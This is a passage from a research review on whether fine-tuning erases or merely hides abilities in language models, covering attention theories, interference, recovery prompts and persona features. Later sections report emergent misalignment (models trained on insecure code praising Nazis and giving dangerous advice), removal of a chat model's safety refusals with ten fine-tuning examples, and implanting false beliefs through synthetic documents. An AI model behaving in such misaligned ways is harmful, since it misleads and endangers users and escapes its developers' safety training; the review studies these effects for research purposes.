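| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, training only small added matrices | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, training all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The 72 heads also kept their roles after fine-tuning. Some work out the position of the right box in the list, some pass that position along, and others use it to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to match that of the arithmetic model.

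However, fine-tuning did more than strengthen a fixed circuit. A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which contained roughly the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

The main limit of this evidence is that entity tracking improved or stayed level in all three models. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can strengthen an existing mechanism, but not that mechanisms used less after fine-tuning survive, which the reweighting view also requires. The test also left each model's feed-forward layers in place, so it would not detect changes in them.

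Pandere and colleagues studied a behaviour that did decline after tuning, which was the model's tendency to follow a terse false claim in the prompt. They ranked attention heads by their influence on whether the model followed the prompt or its own memory. In each of the three model families, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. Silencing the five heads that most strongly pushed the model towards the prompt cut how often the base models followed it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while silencing random heads from the later layers had almost no effect. Silencing the same five heads also had an effect in the tuned models, but a smaller one because those models already seldom followed the prompt.

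This is closer to what reweighting predicts, since the heads that favour the prompt remain and still work. But the comparison covers only attention heads, so it could miss a new block in a feed-forward layer. The strongest connections between components overlapped less than the heads did, especially in Qwen. Earlier work on arithmetic, which Pandere and colleagues cite, likewise found that the important components stayed the same while the connections between them changed.

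### Recovery through the prompt

The reweighting view also predicts that the right prompt can bring back a lost ability. Sun and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 15 classification tasks, one after another, and then looked for such prompts. Each response included a short explanation of the answer, called a rationale.

The errors suggest that the models were using the wrong capability. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, a model might answer "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task that involved sorting questions by topic. Sun and colleagues call the loss "pseudo forgetting" and tried to reverse it in two ways.

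They first supplied the opening words of a correct rationale and let the model continue. Accuracy rose as they supplied more of it. On two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 13B returned steadily to its old level when given the first 40% of the rationale. Llama 2 7B needed 50%, Mistral 7B 60% and Qwen2 0.5B 80%.

The prompt itself might explain the result, so Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o, another language model, whether each partial rationale already gave away the answer.

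| Share of the rationale supplied | Cases that did not give away the answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 30.0% |

With 20% of the rationale, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models recovered only part of their lost accuracy. They recovered all of it when given longer portions, but these often revealed the answer, so this experiment supports a partial recovery at most.

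Sun and colleagues then replaced the rationale in the prompt with a meaningless suffix of punctuation and unrelated words. For each question, they used an automatic, gradient-based search to find a suffix that made a target text more likely. The target was the right answer, the first fifth of a correct rationale, or the first fifth of the rationale the model had written before it forgot the task. They tested 100 questions per task that the model had once answered correctly but now got wrong. With the suffixes, it got more than 90% of them right.

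A suffix that means nothing to a reader can still carry information, because the search selected it for producing a specified output. When the target was the answer itself, the search selected directly for the right label. Many of the tasks have only two or three possible labels, so a search that could push the model towards any label would produce high scores even if the model had lost the ability. Limiting the other targets to the first fifth of a rationale reduces this problem, since those openings rarely reveal the answer. A stronger control would be to run the same search on a model that never learned the task, or to search for suffixes that produce a wrong answer.

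Sun and colleagues' own comparison of rationales is another reason for doubt. They measured how closely the model's new rationales matched the wording of those it wrote before forgetting. On one of the sentence tasks, the score was 0.28 without a suffix and 0.29 with one. Training on some of the old examples raised it to 0.44, and a paraphrase of the original rationale scored 0.66. The suffixes restored the right answers but little of the original wording, and the model still tended to use words from the newer task.

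The suffix experiment therefore shows that these models can still be steered to the right answer, which is a weaker finding than that they retain the ability to work it out. Sun and colleagues also found that the models depended less on the instruction when writing wrong rationales than when writing correct ones, which would fit the idea that attention selects the capability.

### Recovery without help from the prompt

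*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* avoids the problem of helpful prompts by testing recovery with the original questions. It proposes that performance on a task depends on both the underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to the task. Fine-tuning on something new may disrupt the alignment while leaving the knowledge intact.

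To separate the two, the researchers invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new language model on short biographies of 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about people in that group. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data. Early in this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

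The near-complete recovery after retraining on half of the old questions is hard to explain as new learning, because a model without the knowledge should have scored close to zero on the other half. The comparison was also conservative, because the recovered score counted only fully correct answers, while the measure of forgetting checked only the first token.

The early updates changed the weights in nearly the same directions as training on the old questions had, which suggests that they were undoing that training. Later updates, especially in the lower layers, went in very different directions. Freezing the lower layers raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without reducing accuracy on the new ones. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised accuracy on the old questions to 77%.

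The collapse also happened with a different optimiser and with much lower learning rates, only later, so an unstable start to training does not explain it. At the lowest rate in the main series, it took about 1,000 updates instead of about 200. The size of the new task mattered more. There was little forgetting when each task had only 20 or 200 new people, probably because the model could learn about them without large changes to its weights.

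The same work reports that Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model, at first refused every harmful request in a test set. After training on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent, it refused none. After further training on ten refusals, it refused about 99%. This is weaker evidence for reweighting than the biographies, because refusing is easy to learn and ten examples might teach it from scratch. A model without earlier safety training would be the right control.

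Palit and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B stopped recalling old facts while it trained on material about invented people. As training continued on the same material, the model began to recall the old facts again, without old examples or a changed prompt, though its recall then slowly declined. The recovery suggests that the model must have kept the facts while it was failing to recall them.

They explain the recovery with a small network that links each subject to an answer. The shared shift towards the new answers, which causes the collapse, helps the network even before it has learned which answer goes with which subject. A normalisation step keeps the size of the internal state fixed, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, and further training shrinks the shift.

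On the reweighting view, recall should not recover if the shift stays useful. Palit and colleagues tested this by training OLMo on real products and their manufacturers, where the kind of product hints at the answer. Recall of the old facts fell and did not recover. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored recall of most of them, so those facts were still stored in the model. However, the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the test used only one pretrained model.

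At the lowest point of the collapse, the small network still ranked the right answer first among the old answers for most of the old facts. The old answers as a group had fallen below the new ones, but their order relative to each other had barely changed. The KL formula gives the same pattern when every text in a group earns the same reward, although this network had no reward and no penalty.

The finding also makes the distinction between reweighting and suppression less clear. A shared shift in the output changes the odds between two groups of answers, as expected under reweighting, but removing one direction from each weight matrix reverses most of the change, as expected under suppression. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, because suppression describes how the weights produce the change in odds that reweighting describes.

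## The attention view, on which the model stops consulting what it stored

On the attention view, a fine-tuned model still links each name to the right occupation but relies on the wording of the question instead, so it gives a common answer such as "actor". Its answer is still an occupation, whereas the models in Sun and colleagues' experiments gave labels from a different task.

Ghosal and colleagues worked out this view mathematically for a very small transformer, then tested some of its consequences in language models.

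### Fact salience in a one-layer transformer

The small transformer has one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part. A fact, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), consists of a subject s, a relation r and an answer a, with one token for each. In pretraining, the model is trained on these triples. In fine-tuning, a new token p, which represents the wording of a question, replaces r, and the model has to predict a from s and p.

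Each token t has a fixed vector φ(t), which contains a 1 in the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. The model learns two matrices. W_KQ determines how much attention each token receives, and W_V determines what each token contributes to the output. If A_s and A_p are the attention weights on the subject and the question, which sum to one, the scores of all possible answers are

z = A_s W_V φ(s) + A_p W_V φ(p)

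Because the token vectors are so simple, W_V works like a table with a column for every input token and a row for every answer. Fact salience is the entry in the subject's column and the right answer's row:

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

It measures how strongly the subject alone supports the right answer, whatever the attention weights are.

In attention imbalance, the model attends mostly to a question's wording and too little to its subject. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this imbalance can keep a model from recalling facts it has stored. Under mild assumptions, a model that answers every question correctly when its attention is evenly split will get some wrong after a suitable change to W_KQ, even if W_V stays the same.

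The proof considers facts whose answer is not the one the wording favours most. Let d be the favourite's lead over the right answer in the question's column of the table. If the table has no negative entries, the model answers wrongly whenever

A_s · S ≤ A_p · d

The left side is the support the right answer gets from the subject, and the right side is the favourite's lead from the wording. The model therefore fails to recall the fact once A_s/A_p falls to d/S or below, which is the same as A_s falling to d/(S + d) or below. The paper's main text gives d/S as the limit on A_s itself. The two limits are close when S is much larger than d, but the proof supports only the lower one, d/(S + d).

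### Which facts disappear first

Suppose "actor" and "chemist" are the only possible answers. The wording of the question gives "actor" a score of 3 and "chemist" a score of 2, so d is 1 for every chemist. A famous chemist's occupation has a salience of 10 and an obscure chemist's has a salience of 2.5. Neither name gives any support to "actor".

| Attention to the name | Score of "actor" | Score of "chemist" for the famous chemist | Score of "chemist" for the obscure chemist |
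|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.10 | 4.40 | 2.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 2.10 |
| 0.05 | 2.85 | 2.40 | 2.03 |

At an attention of 0.2, the model calls the obscure chemist an actor but still gets the famous one right. At 0.05 it gets both wrong. The errors begin below 1/3.5, or about 0.29, for the obscure chemist and below 1/11, or about 0.09, for the famous one. If a name also gave "actor" some support, the model would get the fact wrong at a higher level of attention, so the inequality is sufficient for an error but not necessary. The model never makes this kind of error about actors, because the wording already favours the right answer.

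The entries of 10 and 2.5 stay in W_V throughout. Someone with access to the matrix could look them up, and making the attention even again would restore both answers.

On this view, weakly stored facts should vanish first as attention to the subject falls and return last as it rises again. Starting from 0.05, attention must rise by about 0.04 to recover the famous chemist's occupation and by about 0.24 for the obscure one's. More precisely, the order depends on d/S rather than S alone, so a weakly stored fact can outlast a stronger one if the wording barely favours its rival.

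### How fine-tuning creates the imbalance

Fine-tuning on one fact changes W_KQ in proportion to

(s_rel − p_rel) · (φ(s)φ(p)ᵀ − φ(p)φ(p)ᵀ)

The term φ(s)φ(p)ᵀ increases attention to the subject, and φ(p)φ(p)ᵀ increases attention to the question token. Attention therefore moves towards the subject when s_rel is larger than p_rel and towards the wording when it is smaller. The relevance of the subject is

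s_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where f contains the model's current probabilities for each answer. This is the subject's support for the right answer minus its average support for the answers the model now gives. The relevance of the question token, p_rel, has the same form with φ(p) in place of φ(s).

In the two-answer example, where each name supports only its own answer, the difference simplifies to

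s_rel − p_rel = (1 − f_a)(S − e)

Here f_a is the probability of the right answer and e is how much the wording favors that answer over its rival. For an actor, e is 1. Training on an obscure actor with a salience of 0.5 moves attention away from the name, because the wording indicates the answer more strongly than the name does. Training on a famous actor with a salience of 10 moves attention towards the name.

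Both updates affect people who are not in the training data. The question token appears in every question with the same wording, so increasing its attention score reduces attention to the name in all of them. Training on obscure actors can therefore make the model forget an obscure chemist's occupation, even though every training example is true.

Well-stored facts counteract the shift, though not necessarily one for one, because each update scales with the remaining error, 1 − f_a, which is smaller for those facts. In this example, questions about chemists also counteract it, however obscure the chemists are, because e is −1 for them and the difference is always positive. The most harmful fine-tuning data would be questions that can be answered from their wording alone, about subjects the model barely knows.

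Ghosal and colleagues prove that after one pass through the pretraining data, a fact's salience is at least proportional to the number of times the fact appeared. The proof requires limits on the size of the weights and on how often the subject appears in other facts. The result gives them a reason to use popularity as a stand-in for salience in larger models, where they cannot read salience from a table.

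### Tests with better-known and lesser-known facts

The synthetic experiments used multi-layer transformers. Some subjects appeared far more often in pretraining than others, but every fact appeared, and the models could recall the facts in their original format. Models fine-tuned on questions about the most popular subjects were about 10 percentage points more accurate than models fine-tuned on questions about the least popular. The gap shrank when the subjects were more equal in popularity or when pretraining lasted longer, as expected if differences in salience cause the gap.

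A separate simulation with a one-layer model tracked attention directly. During fine-tuning, attention to the subject fell towards zero and accuracy dropped steeply.

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a controlled test with real questions about countries, sports and occupations. They took questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", fine-tuned one model on the more popular half and another on the less popular half, and tested both on questions with other answers. A model that had learned to guess from the wording would do badly on this test. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the unpopular half. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as the test included less popular ones. Similarity between the training and test data does not easily explain this, because popular training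 questions helped most with unpopular test questions.

Tests on three larger sets of questions, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, gave similar results. Training on the better-known half of the data beat training on the lesser-known half by 7 points on multiple-choice history questions from MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on Entity Questions. A random half did almost as well as the better-known half, which fits the claim that some well-stored facts can offset the harm from weakly stored ones.

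These experiments compare models trained on different data, so they don't test whether increasing a model's attention to the subject would recover a fact it had lost. They also don't show that fine-tuning made the model worse than the base model. In the controlled test, the base model answered only 20.1% of the questions from a prompt alone, so even training on the less popular data improved the output. The attention measurements also lack a comparison with the base model. In Llama-2-7B, the model trained on popular facts attended more to the subject than the model trained on unpopular ones, but training on popular facts may have raised attention, training on unpopular facts may have lowered it, or both.

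### Measuring attention after fine-tuning

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head's attention weights changed when they fine-tuned four models on other tasks (sentiment classification, translation or questions about a passage). They computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new attention weights, averaged over positions and test examples. Layer averages were about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B.

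The layers whose attention changed most were generally not those that mattered most for the task. Li and colleagues estimated the importance of each connection between components by corrupting the input and calculating how much the connection contributed to the change in output. A large change in attention is therefore weak evidence that attention caused a change in behaviour. The tasks also supply the information needed in the prompt, so the results do not show what happens to attention when a model has to recall a stored fact.

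In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They then fine-tuned some copies of the model on questions about half of these people. They fine-tuned other copies on data in which one attribute, such as the major, came only from people the model had never seen. They tested the copies on the other half of the 2,000 people.

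Training on unknown people cut accuracy on the affected attribute by more than half. Attention to names in the middle and later layers also dropped, compared with the model trained on known people. Both drops grew with the share of unknown people in the data. Removing the remaining known people from the affected attribute's data made both drops larger, even when there were few unknown people. The attention theory predicts this, since the attribute then has no well-stored facts to push attention back towards the names.

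The damage also spread mainly through wording. Dang and colleagues trained on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested rewritten versions of the questions.

| Wording compared with training | Meaning compared with training | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
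| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Performance fell much more on questions with similar words but a different meaning than on questions with different words but the same meaning. In the one-layer model, the shift in attention is likewise tied to the question token, so it affects any question that contains that token.

One result from Dang and colleagues fits this view less well. They added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before fine-tuning. This improved accuracy on real-world questions after training on unknown people, but attention to the subjects of those questions fell further. Their explanation is that training on familiar facts normally increases attention to names, and the penalty prevents this too. Even so, a model can recall more facts while attending less to their subjects, so attention to names is not a reliable measure of whether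 the model uses the facts it has stored.

### Attempts to restore what was lost

Dang and colleagues came closer to testing recovery by changing the order of training. They fine-tuned a model on unknown people first and then on known people, who made up 20% of the data. Accuracy on held-out people came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and attention to names was higher. A model trained on the same data in random order did worse. The benefit extended to attributes that the late examples did not cover, so it did not come simply from relearning the tested facts.

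This is good evidence that the facts survived, but something other than attention may have brought them back. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* attributed a similar recovery to restored task alignment. Late training changes every weight, so a rise in attention could accompany the recovery without causing it.

A more direct test would copy back only the old query and key weights, which determine where a model attends, and leave the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged. In the one-layer theory, this would restore every answer that imbalance had hidden. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) proposes this repair for models that combine ordinary attention with other kinds of layer and lose long-range recall after fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning. It argues that such training gives the query and key weights a useful signal only from nearby tokens, while the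 value weights receive a signal from any distance. But the repair is meant to restore recall of information earlier in the prompt, not of facts stored in the weights.

The nearest equivalent experiment for stored facts goes against the attention view. Once fine-tuning had made their small transformer stop recalling old facts, Palit and colleagues restored one group of weights at a time and measured how much of the shared shift in the model's internal states disappeared.

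| Weights restored | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| Attention value and output | 84% |
| Attention query and key | 11% |
| Input embedding | 2% |
| Normalisation layers | 1% |

Most of the shift came from what the attention heads contributed to the output, and little came from where they attended. This measurement does not count how many facts each repair would restore. The new answers also came from a separate part of the vocabulary, which favours a general push towards new answers. Attention imbalance could play a larger role if old and new facts shared their answers.

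*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar division in a one-layer model that learned to use stored facts in a new format. Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights linking subjects to their attributes, but it greatly changed the value and output weights of the head that handled relations. The result supports the claim that stored links can survive, but the change was again in what a head contributes.

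Prompts can also redirect attention. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasizing a question's key words in the prompt can recover answers that training was meant to remove, and that attention moves back to those words at the same time.

### Interference as a rival explanation

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute the loss to interference between similar subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on an equal mix of facts it knew well and facts it did not know, then tested it on other facts it had known well. In some runs they froze part of the network.

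| Weights trained | Accuracy on the new facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1% | 93% |
| Feed-forward only | 94% | 78% |
| All | 95% | 78% |
| All, but with no new facts in the data | Not applicable | 96% |

The loss was just as large when the query and key weights stayed frozen, so it did not require changing them. Attention could still have shifted, because the feed-forward layers alter the states from which later layers compute their queries and keys. Training only the attention weights did little harm, but it also taught the model almost none of the new facts. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, however, training the whole attention block still led to forgetting.

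A second experiment separates the two explanations more clearly. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The questions, possible answers and amount of training were the same for both. With a million new places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names and by 0 to 4 points after training on the identifiers. With 10,000 places and two intermediate kinds of name, the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities.

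Under the one-layer theory, both sets should do similar damage. The model has not been trained on either kind of place at the start, and the update to the question token lowers attention to every subject, regardless of what the new subject looks like. A deeper model could learn to attend less to identifiers than to names, so the result does not rule out some attention imbalance. But the damage rises steadily with similarity, as expected if interference is the cause.

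Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a memory that links subjects to answers, much like the table W_V. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece changes an old place's scores by an amount proportional to

η · ρ

where η is the learning rate and ρ is the overlap between the two places' representations. Milan overlaps strongly with Bergadena, so its score for Greece rises too, and with enough such updates Greece can overtake Italy. This cannot happen in Ghosal and colleagues' model, because every subject has a vector at right angles to all the others and ρ is always zero. Their theory shows that attention alone can hide facts, but its assumptions exclude the main competing cause.

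Both theories predict that the model loses weakly stored facts first, so observing that order doesn't favour either. On the interference account, the model keeps a fact as long as the correct answer's lead over other answers exceeds the accumulated disturbance, and weakly stored facts have a smaller lead. In Kaplan and colleagues' main model, accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the model had answered correctly under every prompt and by about 21 points on those it had answered correctly under only some.

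The weakest facts, for which the right answer was never the model's first choice under any test prompt, behaved differently. Training only on well-known facts reduced accuracy on them from around 16% to 4% or 5%, while training on the mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. This conflicts with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that well-known training facts are especially useful for lesser-known test facts. The two sets of facts are not identical, since Ghosal and colleagues sorted facts mainly by popularity and Kaplan and colleagues by the model's answers. Still, if training on well-known facts always pulled attention back to the subject, it should not have made these facts harder to recall.

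The theories differ most about repair. If imbalance is the cause, raising attention to "Milan" should restore "Italy", but if interference has raised the score that "Milan" itself gives to "Greece", raising attention to it would strengthen the error.

### Attention and extinction in animal learning

Psychologists have long used a related idea to explain learning in animals. As Dome (2026), in *Why Shared Attention Vectors Fail*, describes it, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that each cue has its own level of attention, which depends on how well the cue has predicted an outcome. In later models built on this idea, the strength of a response to outcome k is

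o_k = Σᵢ w_ki aᵢ

where w_ki is the learned link from cue i to the outcome and aᵢ is the attention to the cue. This has the same form as the one-layer transformer's output. In both, a strong link has little effect when attention is low, and attention moves towards the cues that best reduce the error. The vocabulary differs, however. Mackintosh's "salience" is the attention a cue receives, whereas fact salience is the strength of the link and does not depend on attention.

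Attention also means something different in the two fields. In psychology, it is a lasting tendency in how an animal treats a cue, and researchers infer it from learning or eye movements. A transformer recomputes its attention weights for every input, in many heads and layers, while the query and key matrices that produce them persist from one input to the next. A head's low attention to a name may not matter much, because other heads may already have copied information about the name to another position.

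Dome shows that a single level of attention per cue can fail when a model predicts several outcomes. A cue that is useful for one outcome but irrelevant to the others receives conflicting updates, and in simulations attention to every cue fell to zero. Giving each outcome its own attention levels solved the problem. A transformer can vary its attention with the question, but in Ghosal and colleagues' theory all questions with the same wording share one adjustment, which is why fine-tuning on questions about obscure actors can affect answers about chemists.

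The question of whether a lost response is gone or only hidden arises in animals through extinction. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone will freeze when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing. The simplest explanation is unlearning. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning, each trial changes the strength V of the link by

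ΔV = η(x − V)

where x is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not. At a learning rate of 0.2, 24 tones without a shock would leave less than half a percent of the original strength.

Fear often returns anyway, either after a delay (spontaneous recovery) or after a reminder shock (reinstatement). Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, explain this by supposing that the rat infers a new hidden cause when the shocks stop abruptly. It concludes that it is in a new, safe situation and learns about that, leaving what it learned about the dangerous one unchanged. A delay or a reminder makes the dangerous situation seem likely again.

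The theory implies that shocks should tail off gradually, so that the rat has no reason to infer a new situation and revises the old link instead. In experiments by Gershman and colleagues, some rats received shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 of 24. Their fear returned less than in rats whose shocks stopped at once and in rats that received the same number of shocks with increasing frequency. Song and colleagues' model of these experiments reproduces the order of the results but not the exact rates of freezing, and they chose its settings partly to match the data.

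The attentional account falls between unlearning, which corresponds to erasure, and inferring a new hidden cause, which resembles reweighting. The rat stops attending to the tone because the tone no longer predicts anything. If attention falls faster than the learned link weakens, the link may survive. The response should then return when something makes the tone worth attending to again, whereas on the hidden-cause account it should return when the surroundings resemble the original situation, whether or not attention to the tone has changed.

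Spontaneous recovery has no exact counterpart in a fine-tuned network, whose weights do not change as time passes. But Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proved a result about it for linear attention, a variant that compresses the current text so far into a single matrix M. If k is the vector for a cue, the response to that cue is kM. Each new association adds k′ᵀu to M, where k′ is the new cue's vector and u depends on the outcome. The old response therefore changes by (k·k′)u, which is zero when the two cues' vectors are at right angles. This means that learning about unrelated cues after extinction cannot restore the old response, which stays the same or, in versions where the memory fades over time, shrinks.

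Ordinary attention keeps every earlier token available instead of merging them into one matrix. Qiao trained small models of this kind and showed them a cue with an outcome in one context, then the cue without the outcome in another. When the first context returned, the response recovered by about 39% to 44% beyond the sum of the separate effects of the cue and the context.

These results concern associations a model forms while processing a single text with its weights fixed, so they do not show whether capabilities return after fine-tuning. The proof's condition also fails for the facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, where new and old subjects overlap and training on one changes the response to the other.

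## The salience view, on which concepts become more or less active everywhere

Fine-tuning can change how a model answers prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. On the salience view, this happens because training on narrow data makes some concepts more active and others less active, whatever the model is reading. This kind of salience describes a concept across all contexts, unlike fact salience, which measures one stored link between a subject and an answer.

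Let d be the direction that represents a concept, and let h_base(x) and h_tuned(x) be the two models' internal states on a text x. In its simplest form, the view amounts to

d · h_tuned(x) ≈ d · h_base(x) + c

where c is about the same for every text. A constant shift like this could produce reweighting, because it changes the odds of every behaviour that depends on the concept, including behaviours that no training example rewarded or penalised.

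### Implanted facts in the wrong places

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, argue that training on a single topic may make a model represent that topic too strongly. Most of the model's behaviour lies outside the training data, where the loss does not correct this excess. Slocum had noticed the problem while implanting false facts in models, which sometimes mentioned those facts in only loosely related conversations.

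*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a false claim as true. One claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had won unanimous approval after strong trial results. A model trained on this claim could bring up Relyvrio when a user asked for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

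The researchers also told models that they had recently been trained on some false information and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted topic, but about as often when told that the information was true. Their answers therefore seem to reflect how active the topic was rather than recognition that the information was false.

The researchers made the topic less intrusive by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model saw but did not have to predict. The model could then learn to raise the topic after the tag but not elsewhere. Belief in the false claims stayed strong, so a model can store a claim without it being active everywhere.

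### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

If a topic is active everywhere, it should show up in the model's internal activity on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it at the start of 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five positions, they subtracted the original model's state in a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's state and averaged the result over all the texts to get δ.

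They then steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its state while it answered ordinary requests. A model trained on false facts about cakes responded to a request for a joke with a cake-baking method. The researchers also converted δ into the words most strongly associated with it. They gave the steered responses and these words to an AI agent and asked it to identify what each of 33 models had been trained on. The agent identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

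Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they restored the original model's activity along δ and left everything else as it was:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

Here P keeps only the part of a state that lies along δ, and I leaves a state unchanged. In three small models, the repair increased the loss on the fine-tuning data, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary web text, the repair reduced the loss in the Qwen and Llama models but not in the Gemma model, where replacing activity along other directions was also disruptive.

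Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning set largely removed the traces. Even one pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced them considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could, on average, identify no more than the broad topic. But the mixing also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well.

These results limit what narrow fine-tuning can show about ordinary training. Developers train chat assistants on a wide variety of tasks, and Minder and colleagues found few or no detectable traces of such training. A concept that is active everywhere after training on 40,000 documents about cakes may therefore be so because the data is narrow. Cloud and Slocum point out that the narrow case still matters in practice, since companies let customers fine-tune models on their own small datasets.

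The strength of a trace is also a poor guide to the strength of the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to show quirks such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were often harder to detect inside the model when the researchers had mixed the examples into its original preference training instead of adding a separate round of fine-tuning.

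### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of harmful response makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. In the original experiment, a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the rate of misbehavior depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

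Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, asked which concepts such training changes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few features drawn from a very long list:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is that feature's activity, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

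Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance. They used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each of these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

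The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play such a character. Several others represented sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Raising the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

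Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Playing a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the training data more probable, so fine-tuning amplifies that character, and the model then plays it when answering questions on other subjects too.

Nadaf's experiments support the claim that the persona exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a careful one. The model's internal activity differed between the two readings along similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these shared directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the shared directions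 also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn that behaviour without the persona.

It is less clear why training produces the broad change rather than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn only the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. If so, they can't first learn the task by adopting the persona, although adopting it may lower the loss further.

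### Features that fall

The same training also makes some concepts less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features in the same autoencoder whose activity fell most. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour concerned explanations, answers to questions or advice.

The feature whose activation fell most is most active on the token that opens each assistant message, and it is common in web pages with a clear, instructional tone. When the researchers increased its activation, misalignment and the share of incoherent answers both fell below 1% in every misaligned model.

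| Type of feature | Effect of bad-advice training | Making the same change in the original model | Reversing it in a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned persona | Activity rises | Causes misalignment | Reduces misalignment |
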